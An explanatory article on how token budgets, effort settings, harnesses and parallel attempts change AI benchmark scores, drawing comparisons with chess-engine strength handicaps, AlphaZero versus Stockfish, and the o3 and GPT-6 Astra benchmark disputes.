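# How run-time settings change what an AI system can do, and how stated capability levels can mislead

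## What sets a model's performance at run time, and how a stated level can mislead

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training fixes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn a prompt into a reply. The model's performance also depends on how much computing, time and software it may use, which is set by its operator, the person or company that runs it. Suppose a model solves 30% of the problems in a test when it can use 1 million tokens on each, 45% at 10 million and 60% at 100 million. A company could truthfully report any of these three scores for the same weights.

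Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it works on a task, as distinct from the computing used to train it. The three invented scores, plotted against the number of tokens allowed, form a capability curve, and each point on the curve is the model's effective capability at that setting. The 60% score alone doesn't show whether the curve would keep climbing at a billion tokens or is close to a plateau, where more compute no longer raises the score. This is why the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests real models at rising budgets.

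### The controls

The bluntest control is a hard cap on tokens. Anthropic's *adaptive thinking* page describes the cap on Claude models as a strict limit on reasoning and visible reply combined. The cap applies to a single request, but an agent, meaning a model that calls outside tools in a loop, makes many requests during one job. An operator who wants a token budget for the whole job therefore has to enforce it by other means.

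When a test caps how long a model can reason, the score depends on how the tester treats runs that hit the cap. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) ran Qwen3-14B, a freely downloadable model, eight times on each of 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. The model finished with the right answer within 512 tokens of reasoning in 18.2% of runs. When the researchers stopped the unfinished runs at 512 tokens and made the model choose an option immediately, accuracy was 59.7%. A report could give either figure as "accuracy at 512 tokens".

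With answers forced in this way, Qwen3-14B in the same study got 50.4% of the MMLU-Pro questions right with no reasoning, 60.0% at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048 and 76.6% at 8,192. It got 76.4% at 16,384, so accuracy had levelled off. The point where this happens varies with the task, and not in an obvious way, so a token cap that is high enough for one test may be too low for another. In *LLM Complexity*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) generated one long reasoning trace per problem, cut it at successive points between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens and asked for an answer at each cut. One of their models needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy at sorting a list of 80 items, which is easy for an ordinary program, than at some problems that computer scientists class as far harder.

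An effort setting is a label, such as low, medium or high, that the operator sends with the task and that the developer has trained the model to respond to. For gpt-oss, a pair of downloadable models from OpenAI, the label is a line of text near the start of the prompt, and no level has a target length. Anthropic's guide to the setting, *Effort*, calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, a Claude model still reasons about a hard problem, but less than it would at high effort. It also makes fewer tool calls at lower effort, and in long agent jobs Claude Haiku 5.5 becomes more likely to skip a search or a check. The levels are not equivalent across models. Anthropic warns that a given level does not produce the same amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 as on Claude Sonnet 5.

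Moving up one level can make a model much more expensive to run. Willison (2026), a programmer who asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, tested Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen at two levels. At high effort, the drawing took 19 seconds and 5,311 output tokens, and cost 3.99 cents. At the next level up, it took 2 minutes 36 seconds and 31,477 tokens, and cost 23.61 cents, about six times as much. Willison thought the second drawing could compete with one from a sister model that costs more per token. One drawing per level is weak evidence about quality, but it gives a reasonable idea of how much an operator saves by choosing the lower setting.

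Telling a model its budget in words has much less effect. When Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B that it had at most 512 tokens for reasoning about graduate-level science questions, the median trace ran to about 3,740 tokens, and fewer than 2% of runs stayed within the limit. When they raised the stated limit to 16,384, the median rose only to 3,925.

According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a model with adaptive thinking determines whether to think and how much based on each request, and the operator can only steer it toward more or less thinking. Older Claude models took a fixed thinking budget in tokens, but according to Anthropic's *extended thinking* guide, the model might not use all of a large budget. Two runs at the same setting can therefore use very different amounts of compute, and a tester has to count the tokens afterwards to know how much each run used.

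A model's label is a poor guide to how many tokens it writes. Marie (2026), in *Disable “Thinking,” Still Get Thousands of Tokens*, found that several models released as "Instruct", the usual name for models that answer directly, still write thousands of tokens of working on competition mathematics. An Instruct version of a small Qwen3 model scored nearly 30 points higher on AIME, an American mathematics contest, than the original model did with thinking switched off. When a model really does answer without reasoning, its accuracy can fall sharply. Willison had another Qwen model add pairs of numbers of up to 13 digits and reply in words. Without reasoning, it got 1,195 of 5,070 sums right, or 24%. With medium reasoning, on a much smaller sample, it got 167 of 169 right.

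Tools belong on the list because a calculator would have got all of those sums right with no reasoning. The software that supplies a model's tools, manages its memory and determines when it stops is called a harness. Wu and colleagues had good reason to forbid tools in their experiments, because a model that can run code could sort a list in one line, and its score would then reflect the harness more than the reasoning.

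The harness may also run several attempts in parallel. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. To benefit from this, the operator needs a way to pick out the successful attempt, such as software tests or a proof checker. Without one, the operator can take the most common answer, which helps only when that answer is right. A related method divides the work among sub-agents, which are copies of a model. Willison (2026), in *GPT-5.6*, reported that OpenAI built this method into the programming interface of its GPT-5.6 models.

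Long jobs fill up a model's context, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. The harness then has to drop or compress earlier work. Willison notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, automatically summarises previous turns at that point. The model loses whatever the summary omits unless it can look it up again.

Anthropic tells users of its Claude app that higher effort makes them reach their usage limits faster. A subscriber who wants many answers will tend to choose lower effort, and may seldom use the level at which the developer ran its tests.

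These controls combine to give many configurations. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, counted 72 for GPT-5.6, across two products, three models, six effort levels and two speeds.

Model size differs from Raschka's other three factors because changing it changes the model itself. GPT-5.6 comes as Sol, Terra and Luna, and moving from Sol to Luna replaces a larger model with a smaller one. An operator can do this behind a single product name by routing some requests to the smaller model. It can also store the weights at lower numerical precision, using fewer bits for each number, which saves memory but may reduce accuracy. The user may notice worse answers in all these cases, and raising the effort setting does not restore the original weights. Higher effort may still make up for the difference: Raschka suggests that Luna at extra high effort may be both better and cheaper than Sol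 at medium. Carlon and colleagues reported the precision they used (16-bit numbers for the Qwen models and OpenAI's own compressed release for gpt-oss), without which nobody could be sure of repeating the test on the same model.

### Effort settings at matched reasoning lengths

When a model gives shorter answers at low effort, it may be reasoning more efficiently or just stopping sooner. Final scores don't show which, but Carlon and colleagues designed their August 2026 study to distinguish the two.

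They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the 500 MMLU-Pro questions and the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, at low, medium and high effort, three times per question. For each low- or medium-effort run, they cut the high-effort run on the same question to the same number of tokens, ended its reasoning there and checked which option the model then favoured. Each comparison was therefore between finished reasoning and reasoning of the same length that was usually unfinished.

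Lower effort beat high effort in all eight comparisons, by 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points, mainly because the lower-effort runs had stopped and committed to an answer. The researchers cut runs off at 512 tokens and sorted the pairs by which runs had finished. Pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished contributed 3.4 to 15.8 points to the gap. Pairs in which neither run had finished contributed between −1.0 and +3.2 points, and the researchers could not distinguish the difference within that group from zero in any of the eight comparisons. High effort can be more accurate when it is allowed to finish, so the study warns that a shorter trace may show only that the model stopped sooner.

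A model that stops early and is wrong also tends to be very confident in its answer, which accuracy scores don't measure. In 21% to 36% of the finished lower-effort runs, the model gave the correct option a probability below one in ten thousand, compared with 0.2% to 12% of the interrupted high-effort runs.

Some run-time controls do more than change when a model stops reasoning. Telling Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and quickly reach a usable answer raised its MMLU-Pro score from 59.7% to 63.5% at 512 tokens. Among pairs in which neither run had finished, the gain was still 2.7 points. At 2,048 tokens, the overall gain was an uncertain 1.0 point.

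The study covers two families of fairly small models and relies mainly on multiple-choice questions, so its percentages can't be assumed to hold for the largest systems or for agents that work for hours. But it shows that the ranking of two settings can depend on a third. Low effort can beat high effort under a tight deadline and lose to it without one, so a developer could truthfully report either result.

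### Four ways a stated level misleads

We call a stated level misreported if it leads a reader to expect performance different from what the system shows at the setting that matters to that reader. A level can be true and still be misreported, because misreporting depends on who is reading and what they need to know. The invented model shows how this can happen.

A company may test a model with a larger token budget than its product allows. For example, it might announce a score of 60% from runs at 100 million tokens but sell a product that stops at 1 million, where the model scores only 30%. If the test is public, anyone with an account can discover the gap by repeating the test at the product's default setting.

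A safety evaluation can fail in the other direction, by measuring at a lower setting than a capable actor could use. A regulator who reads "30%" learns little about what a well-funded criminal group could achieve with 100 million tokens. Different settings can reasonably serve different purposes. Anthropic, for example, recommends high effort as the starting point for Claude Fable 5.2 and reserves the maximum mainly for measuring the model's ceiling. But a reader who mistakes a figure for ordinary use for the ceiling may underestimate what the model can do. Finding the ceiling is expensive because the tester has to keep raising the budget until the score stops improving. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, it is only a lower bound.

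A stated level may also be right when it is published and wrong a month later because someone has changed a setting. Willison (2025), in *Introducing GPT-5.1 for developers*, reported that OpenAI made "none" the default reasoning effort when it brought GPT-5.1 to developers. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort where Claude Opus 5 defaulted to high, so a program that doesn't specify the setting runs at lower effort when its owner switches to the newer model. Operators have also lowered defaults in products already on sale, including Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol. Changes can also raise capability. A better harness or cheaper tokens might bring the 60% within reach of people who could previously afford only 30%, and a safety assessment written before the change would then be too low. If a score is published with its date and setting, readers can at least compare it with current practice.

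Finally, the company may report "45%" without stating the setting. Each reader then assumes one from habit. A customer is likely to assume the product's default and a regulator the model's best effort, and in this example both are wrong. Marie argues that comparing models on accuracy alone is increasingly misleading unless the tester also reports how many tokens each model needed. A figure without its setting is also the hardest to check, since nobody can repeat a test without knowing how it was run.

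### Error, flattering choice and deception

A stated level can mislead by honest mistake. A company might publish a score of 60% while its customers get 30% because the people who wrote the announcement copied the figure from the research team and did not know that the product ran at a lower budget. Errors can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic notes that an output cap sized for replies without thinking is often too small once thinking is turned on, so a tester who keeps an old cap may record interrupted runs as failures.

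Suppose the writers had all three scores, chose the highest, and put the budget in a footnote. This makes the model look better without saying anything false. A careful reader can find the setting, but a hurried one will expect too much of the model. How much blame the writers deserve depends on how easy the footnote is to find and whether the company also published the lower scores.

The statement is deceptive only if its writers know that customers will get 30% and intend them to believe they will get 60%. A developer could also deceive a regulator in the opposite direction, by cutting the token budget so that its model stays below a danger threshold and then presenting the result as the most the model can do.

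The same figure appears in all three versions of the announcement. The versions differ in what the writers knew about the setting in use, what they disclosed, and what they did once someone pointed out the gap. Evidence on those points comes from internal messages, configuration records and testimony. An outsider who repeats the test can confirm the gap and measure it, but cannot determine its cause.

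## Chess programs with adjustable strength

A chess program, or engine, first beat the human world champion in 1997, and engines have kept improving since. Most people who play against an engine want it to play below its full strength, so programmers build in controls that weaken it. Chess also has an established way of measuring strength, which can show fairly precisely how much a given setting weakens an engine.

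A conventional engine searches through possible sequences of moves by both sides, scores the positions it reaches, and picks the move that leads to the best score if the opponent also plays well. The simplest way to weaken it is to limit the search's time, number of positions or depth, which is the number of half-moves the engine looks ahead. The "Strength in %" control in Arena, a program for running engines, restricts an engine to the chosen percentage of its normal time, according to the forum thread *How do you select a lower level of playing strength in Arena*. In another forum thread, *UCI_Elo* (2019), Patrice Duhamel explained that he slowed his engine, Cheese, by adding very small pauses after every so many positions. Below a certain strength, he also added random noise to its scores.

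A depth limit is hard to compare across engines because they skip different numbers of moves. Stockfish's developers estimate that their engine, one of the strongest, considers about 1.5 of the 20 to 40 moves usually available at each turn when it searches to depth 50. At that rate, the search covers about 640 million positions (1.5^50). An engine that considered 30 moves at every turn would cover a similar number by depth 6.

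### What a cut in thinking time costs

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. The difference between two ratings predicts the score of a match, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. If player A has rating *R*_A and player B has rating *R*_B, A's expected score per game is

*E*_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

Equal players each expect 50%, and a player who is 100 points ahead expects 64%.

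*Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023) reposts Stockfish test data that can be used to estimate how much thinking time affects playing strength. With 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move, Stockfish was 327 Elo points stronger on eight processor threads than on one. The eight-thread version was 66 points weaker than a one-thread version given eight times as long. Adding the two differences suggests that eight times the thinking time adds about 393 points, or 131 per doubling. If two identical copies play each other and the operator cuts one copy's time to an eighth, its expected score falls from 50% to 1 / (1 + 10^(393/400)), or about 9%.

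Extra thinking time adds less strength in longer games. In the same data, making Stockfish 1% faster gained 2.10 Elo points in 10-second games but only 1.43 in one-minute games. In the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, a contributor called JayRod traced a common rule of thumb, 100 points per doubling, to a 2011 book by Monty Newborn. By that rule, cutting thinking time to an eighth lowers a program's rating by 300 points, giving it an expected score of 15% against the same program with full time.

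Some of the decline at higher levels comes from the way Elo treats draws. Strong engines draw most of their games against each other, and draws pull the ratings together. Adam Hair, another contributor to the thread, tested the engine Gaviota against a copy that searched twice as many positions. The benefit of doubling shrank as play improved, but it shrank much less when he left out the draws. An engine's rating may therefore level off before its moves stop improving.

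### How Stockfish plays badly on purpose

Stockfish's Skill Level setting runs from 0 to 20, and any level below 20 handicaps the engine. According to Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the handicapped engine looks for at least four candidate moves instead of only the best one. It searches one half-move deeper at a time and picks its move when the search reaches a depth of 1 plus the skill level, which is depth 1 for level 0 and depth 11 for level 10. To pick, it adds a partly random bonus to the scores of the weaker candidates, with larger bonuses at lower levels, and chooses the move with the highest adjusted score.

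The random part also depends on how much the candidates differ. A July 2026 code change, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1817* (2026), shows that Stockfish takes the gap between the best and worst candidates, caps it at the value of one pawn, and multiplies it by a random number whose range depends on the level. If the best candidate scores 0.5 pawns in the engine's favour and the second-best scores 0.4, the engine prefers the second when its bonus is more than 0.1 pawns larger than the first's.

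In a 2025 copy of Stockfish's source code, the search continues after this choice until the time is up, and the program then swaps the weaker move into first place. At level 10, anything the search finds beyond depth 11 therefore has no effect on the move played. Someone who measured only processor load would have no reason to suspect a handicap.

At high levels, the program may run out of time before its search reaches the chosen depth. Searching for four moves then also weakens its play, because it leaves less time to find the best one. *Useful data*, a page in Stockfish's documentation, puts the loss at about 199 Elo points in one-minute games.

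The whole-number levels are far apart in strength. In 2019, Joost VandeVondele, a Stockfish developer, measured a jump of about 143 points between levels 10 and 11. His solution, reposted in *Stockfish* (2019), was to allow fractional levels and round them at random. At level 10.3, the engine uses level 11 about 30% of the time and level 10 otherwise.

### Setting a target rating

Most users would rather ask for an opponent rated 1500 than for level 4. The Universal Chess Interface (UCI), the set of commands that most chess software uses to control engines, has two options for this. UCI_LimitStrength turns the handicap on, and UCI_Elo sets the target rating. Stockfish converts the target into a fractional skill level, so setting a rating weakens its moves by the same method as setting a skill level.

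To find the right conversion, VandeVondele ran a tournament between copies of Stockfish with different targets and two other engines, goldfish and sungorus. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019) reproduces his method and results. Each engine had one minute per game plus 0.6 seconds per move, and 64 megabytes of memory for storing positions. The games started from positions in a fixed file. Elo ratings are relative, so he fixed goldfish at 2000 and calculated the other ratings from that.

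The copy with a target rating of 2014 had a measured rating of 2030.5, and the one with a target of 1375 measured 1407.1. The targets fit the measured ratings well. Although VandeVondele wrote that all 17 matched within the margin of error, 15 did, and the other two, 2471 and 2562, fell outside it by a few points.

VandeVondele acknowledged that the anchor to outside ratings was weaker. Goldfish and sungorus were about 200 points apart in his tournament but 300 apart on CCRL, a public rating list from which he took goldfish's approximate rating. He described the calibration as mostly about internal consistency. It shows that a target of 2014 is stronger than one of 1923 by about the right amount, but it is much less informative about how either would do against other engines, and it involved no human players.

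The rating also depends on how much time the players have. Once Stockfish has had enough time to reach the depth set by its skill level, more time will not improve its move. An opponent without a handicap plays better with more time, so the same Stockfish setting earns a lower rating against it in slow games than in fast ones.

Stockfish's developers have recalibrated the option since 2019, but target ratings are still hard to compare across engines. In *skill levels of engines Stockfish, Igel, Phalanx, Crafty*, JoAnn Peeler estimated that Stockfish 15.1 needed a target of about 2150 to play at a CCRL strength of around 2700, while Komodo Dragon 3.2 needed about 2650 for the same strength. These are one forum member's estimates, but a 500-point difference between settings that are supposed to mean the same thing is hard to attribute to noise. Rasmus Althoff, who wrote the engine CT800, said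 in *UCI_Elo* that his own scale "isn't really calibrated to anything". He meant it to let weaker players have fun, and it seemed to do that.

### Programs trained to play like people

Maia, introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), is instead designed to predict the move a human player of a given strength would make. The original Maia consists of nine neural networks, each trained on games by players at a different rating level, from 1100 to 1900. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced them with one network for all skill levels, trained on 169 million games.

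Maia chooses a move directly from its network's predictions. It does not search ahead, as *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) explains. A weakened Stockfish may find an excellent move and then replace it with a random inferior one, while the 1100 version of Maia tends to make mistakes that are common among players rated 1100. The two could therefore be very different to play against even if they had the same rating.

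An operator who turns off Stockfish's handicap immediately gets a superhuman opponent. Maia has no comparable switch, because it was never trained to play better than the people it imitates.

### How rating lists publish their conditions

Volunteers test engines against each other and publish the results as rating lists. The best known are CCRL (Computer Chess Rating Lists) and CEGT (Chess Engines Grand Tournament). Their testers own computers of different speeds, so each list defines its time control on a reference processor. CCRL's main list, for example, allows 15 minutes for 40 moves on that processor, and testers with faster machines shorten the time to compensate. Both organisations keep separate lists for fast and slow games.

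A smaller list, *scct 10m2s rating 2021* (2021), states its test conditions in a few lines. The title gives the time limit, 10 minutes per game plus 2 seconds per move. Below the ratings, the compiler names the processor and says that each game used two cores and 128 megabytes of memory for storing positions. The notes also cover the opening positions, the endgame files and whether engines could think during the opponent's turn. The compiler set the rating of one engine, Shredder 13, at 3275 and calculated the others relative to it. Setting it at 3300 would have raised every rating by 25 points with no change in how the engines played.

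The time allowed for a game can affect the gap between two engines as well as their individual ratings. A contributor to the forum thread *The Stockfish ELO problem* compared two versions of Stockfish, one that scores positions with a neural network and one that uses older handwritten rules. The neural network version was much better when both searched few positions, but the handwritten version had almost caught up at 256 million positions. A rating list based on fast games would therefore show a big difference between the two, while one based on very slow games might show hardly any.

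Opening positions matter for a similar reason. Stockfish's developers say that top engines draw nearly every game from a balanced start, so testers often choose positions that give one side a clear advantage. This produces more wins and losses and spreads the ratings out. The developers also warn that measuring small differences between top engines usually takes tens of thousands of games. They do not give Stockfish a single Elo rating, saying only that it is higher than any human's.

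### AlphaZero against Stockfish

In December 2017, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that its program AlphaZero had taught itself chess in a few hours and beaten Stockfish. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games and drew the other 72. This is a score of 64%, equivalent to a lead of about 100 Elo points.

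AlphaZero started from the rules alone and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses both to choose which lines to examine. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions per second in chess, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

Each program had one minute per move. AlphaZero ran on a machine with four TPUs, Google's specialised chips for neural networks. Stockfish 8 ran on 64 processor threads with 1 gigabyte of hash, the memory an engine uses to store positions it has already analysed. Silver and colleagues wrote that they chose settings to match computer chess tournaments and that Stockfish played at its "strongest skill level". Stockfish's handicap was indeed off, but an engine at full skill can still play below its best if its other settings are poor.

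Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original programmers, told the website Chess.com that the time control and settings were strange. Stockfish normally spends more time on difficult moves, and a fixed minute per move made that impossible. The version was a year old and ran on far more threads than anyone had tested thoroughly, with too little hash memory for that number. Other critics objected that Stockfish had no opening book, a file of prepared first moves.

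Stockfish's current guidance supports the complaint about memory. The guidance is to use 64 megabytes of hash per thread for a game with one minute per side, or 4 gigabytes for 64 threads. DeepMind gave Stockfish a quarter of that for much longer games. The comparison is rough because the guidance is for recent versions, and it can't show how many games Stockfish lost because of the shortage.

DeepMind addressed most of these objections in a revised paper, published in *Science* in December 2018. Stockfish now had 44 processor cores, 32 gigabytes of hash memory and endgame tablebases, which record perfect play for positions with few pieces. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move and could divide the time freely among its moves. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won matches against a newer development version of Stockfish, against Stockfish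 with a strong opening book, and against Stockfish from a set of positions used in engine tournaments.

AlphaZero scored about 57% in the 1,000 games, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 52 points, half its lead in the first match. Better settings for Stockfish may explain part of the drop. But the games were also longer, and longer games between strong engines produce more draws, so comparing the two results doesn't show exactly how much the 2017 settings weakened Stockfish.

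DeepMind also tested the programs with unequal thinking time. AlphaZero still outscored Stockfish when it had a tenth of Stockfish's time, and Stockfish began to outscore AlphaZero only when it had 30 times as much. This is strong evidence that AlphaZero's advantage did not depend on the exact time settings.

The rerun showed that AlphaZero could beat a properly configured Stockfish of the time. It could not show which program was better on equal hardware, because the two needed different kinds of chip. Stockfish ran on ordinary processors and could not use TPUs. In the 2017 match, AlphaZero examined about 900 times fewer positions per second than Stockfish, but each one took far more arithmetic. Equal thinking time is a clear rule for a match, but it doesn't mean equal computing. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so the volunteers behind the rating lists could not test it on their own machines.

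The 2017 paper understated what Stockfish could do, which made AlphaZero's margin of victory harder to interpret. There is no evidence that DeepMind weakened Stockfish on purpose. DeepMind published the thread count, hash size and time control, and critics used those details to identify the problem.

### Trading training for thinking time

DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate AlphaZero's practice games and another 64 to train its networks, but the finished program needed only four to play. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far computing during training can replace computing during play, and vice versa.

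Jones chose Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The rules are simple, and changing the board size makes the game easier or harder. He trained about 200 small AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training. Pairs of snapshots then played 1,024 games against each other. The existing program MoHex can play perfectly on these boards, so he used perfect play as the fixed point of his Elo scale.

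Between random and perfect play, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points. Jones summarised this as a rule that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. He credits Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, with pointing out that a simple game gives the same result. If each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins, a player with twice as many draws wins exactly two thirds of the time.

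During training, every model searched 64 positions per move. Jones then took some of the 9×9 snapshots and varied this number from 1 to 512 without changing their weights. More search made them much stronger until they reached a plateau. By comparing snapshots of equal strength, he found that ten times more training compute could replace about 15 times more test-time compute. If a model needed to search 300 positions per move, ten times more training compute could let it play equally well with about 20. Another tenfold increase would bring it close to one position, the minimum.

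At this exchange rate, extra training doesn't always reduce total compute, because training happens once but every game uses test-time compute. On Jones's figures, a tenfold increase in training adds nine times the original training compute and cuts the compute used in play by 14/15. That lowers the total only if the original model would have used more than about 9.6 times its training compute over all the games it ever played. An operator who expects few games would use less compute by training less and letting the model search more.

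Jones was surprised that test-time compute could so easily be exchanged for training compute, since he had expected it to improve play much less than the same amount of training compute. His explanation was that a search during play only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve the model's play in every position it might meet.

Other work supports some of these findings. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to some of Jones's test-time results and accurately predicted the strength of the same model with larger searches. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found a similar effect of training compute in the board games Connect Four and Pentago. Neither result confirms that the 10-to-15 exchange rate holds outside Hex, and Jones's largest board was only 9×9. If language models have a comparable trade-off,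 it would matter for laws that classify a model by its training compute alone, because the operator can add compute at run time.

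## OpenAI's o3 and GPT-6 Astra: announced scores and the settings behind them

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. Its most striking scores came from runs that used far more compute than ordinary use would. When a model called o3 went on sale four months later, it scored lower on the same benchmarks.

### o3 on ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. People generally find the puzzles easy, but OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o scored only 5%.

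ARC Prize tested the preview at two compute levels, at OpenAI's direction. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) gives the results for 100 unpublished puzzles. With 6 samples (separate attempts) per puzzle, o3 solved 75.7%. With 1,024 samples it solved 87.5%, using about 172 times as much compute.

The extra compute went into more attempts of about the same length. The smaller run used 33.5 million tokens and the larger one 5.7 billion, or about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both. ARC Prize did not know how o3 got from so many attempts to one answer, but guessed that some kind of evaluator model guided the search. Each doubling of compute added about 1.6 percentage points to the score, which over the whole range cut the number of unsolved puzzles roughly in half.

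o3 had no price yet, so ARC Prize had to estimate what the runs cost, and its estimates moved a great deal. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted a cost of $6,677 for the smaller setting on 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each, and no figure at all for the larger setting. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the rates of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model. Mike Knoop, one of the foundation's founders, thought o1-pro was the closer comparison because of the amount of test-time compute involved, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. The same 400 puzzles now came to $66,772.

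*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists estimated costs of $200 and $20,000 per puzzle for the two runs on the unpublished puzzles. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched again, this time basing its estimates on the price of o3-pro, and they fell to $26 and $4,560. These revisions could have changed the ranking, because the 75.7% score took first place on a public leaderboard with a spending limit of $10,000. At $200 per puzzle, that run would have cost $20,000 and exceeded the limit.

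ARC Prize also disclosed that OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI could say how much it had helped.

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it again. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, the model usually timed out or failed to respond, answering only 37 of the 100 puzzles and getting 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept this result off its leaderboard because answers to the easier puzzles tended to come back first. Counting the missing answers as wrong would have given about 30%. ARC Prize later published a high-effort score of 60.8%, at $0.50 per puzzle. o3-pro scored 59.3%, at $4.16 per puzzle.

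OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3, which ARC Prize tested in April, was a different model from the one tested in December. The released model offered less test-time compute, could take images as input, had been trained further for chat and other products, and had not been trained directly on the puzzles. ARC Prize relabelled its December results "o3-preview". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, treated the April results as a failed replication in *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, contrasting "the surprising 75% that was advertised" with what the released models could do. He was right that buyers could not get the December scores, but ARC Prize had not repeated the December experiment.

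These differences occurred together, so the scores don't show how much each one contributed to the drop from 75.7% to 60.8%. Less compute and less training on the puzzles would tend to lower the score. Tuning for products could raise or lower it.

### o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute. Models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored below 2% on it, while o3 scored just over 25% in the December demonstration (Fortune, 2025). On 18 April 2025, Epoch published its own test of the released model, which scored about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*).

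Compute may account for most of the gap. Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, said during the demonstration that o3 had passed 25% with aggressive test-time compute settings, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that roughly matched Epoch's later result. If that figure came from the same preview running with less compute, compute alone could explain nearly all of the gap.

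Epoch also thought OpenAI might have used a November 2024 version with 180 problems, while Epoch used a February 2025 version with 290. If the later version contained all 180 earlier problems, and o3 solved the same quarter of them (45) but none of the new ones, its score would fall from 25% to 15.5%. So if the earlier problems were all kept, the new ones could explain at most about two thirds of the 15-point drop. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the drop is about four times the standard error for sets of these sizes.

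Epoch also suggested that OpenAI had used a more powerful internal harness. OpenAI published too little about its set-up for anyone to estimate how much this may have added to the score. The effect of the change of model is just as hard to measure, because the versions also differed in compute.

Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said on a livestream that the company had optimised the released model for speed and real-world use, and that this might lead to benchmark "disparities". Candid.Technology quotes Zhou as saying that the changes made the model "more cost efficient" and more useful. That is a sensible reason to sell a different model, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI kept the same name, which made it easy for readers to attach December's scores to April's product.

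OpenAI's relationship with Epoch made the original claim harder to trust. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became public in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, and concedes that Epoch had not been clear enough about the arrangement. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, with a verbal agreement not to train on them. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but it had run the test itself on problems it already had, and outsiders had to rely on its report of the result until Epoch could test a model.

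Chen's remark about compute counts in OpenAI's favour, because it told anyone watching closely that the 25% score required an unusual setting. It did not tell them how much that setting cost or whether it would ever go on sale. OpenAI may not have known in December whether it would sell the setting, but it knew by April. If it had then stated plainly, beside the new model, that the old scores no longer applied, it would have prevented most of the confusion. The evidence suggests that OpenAI is more likely to have chosen flattering figures than to have deliberately deceived people.

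### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark made up of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize published the 99.9% the same day, along with 62.7% for the same model in a different harness.

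The dispute over harnesses had begun in July, when OpenAI could not understand why its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to how ARC Prize's harness handled memory. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

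OpenAI turned on two settings in its API, retained reasoning and compaction. Retained reasoning lets the model use its earlier private thinking on later turns. Compaction summarises a long history instead of cutting it off, as ARC Prize's harness would. With both on, Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

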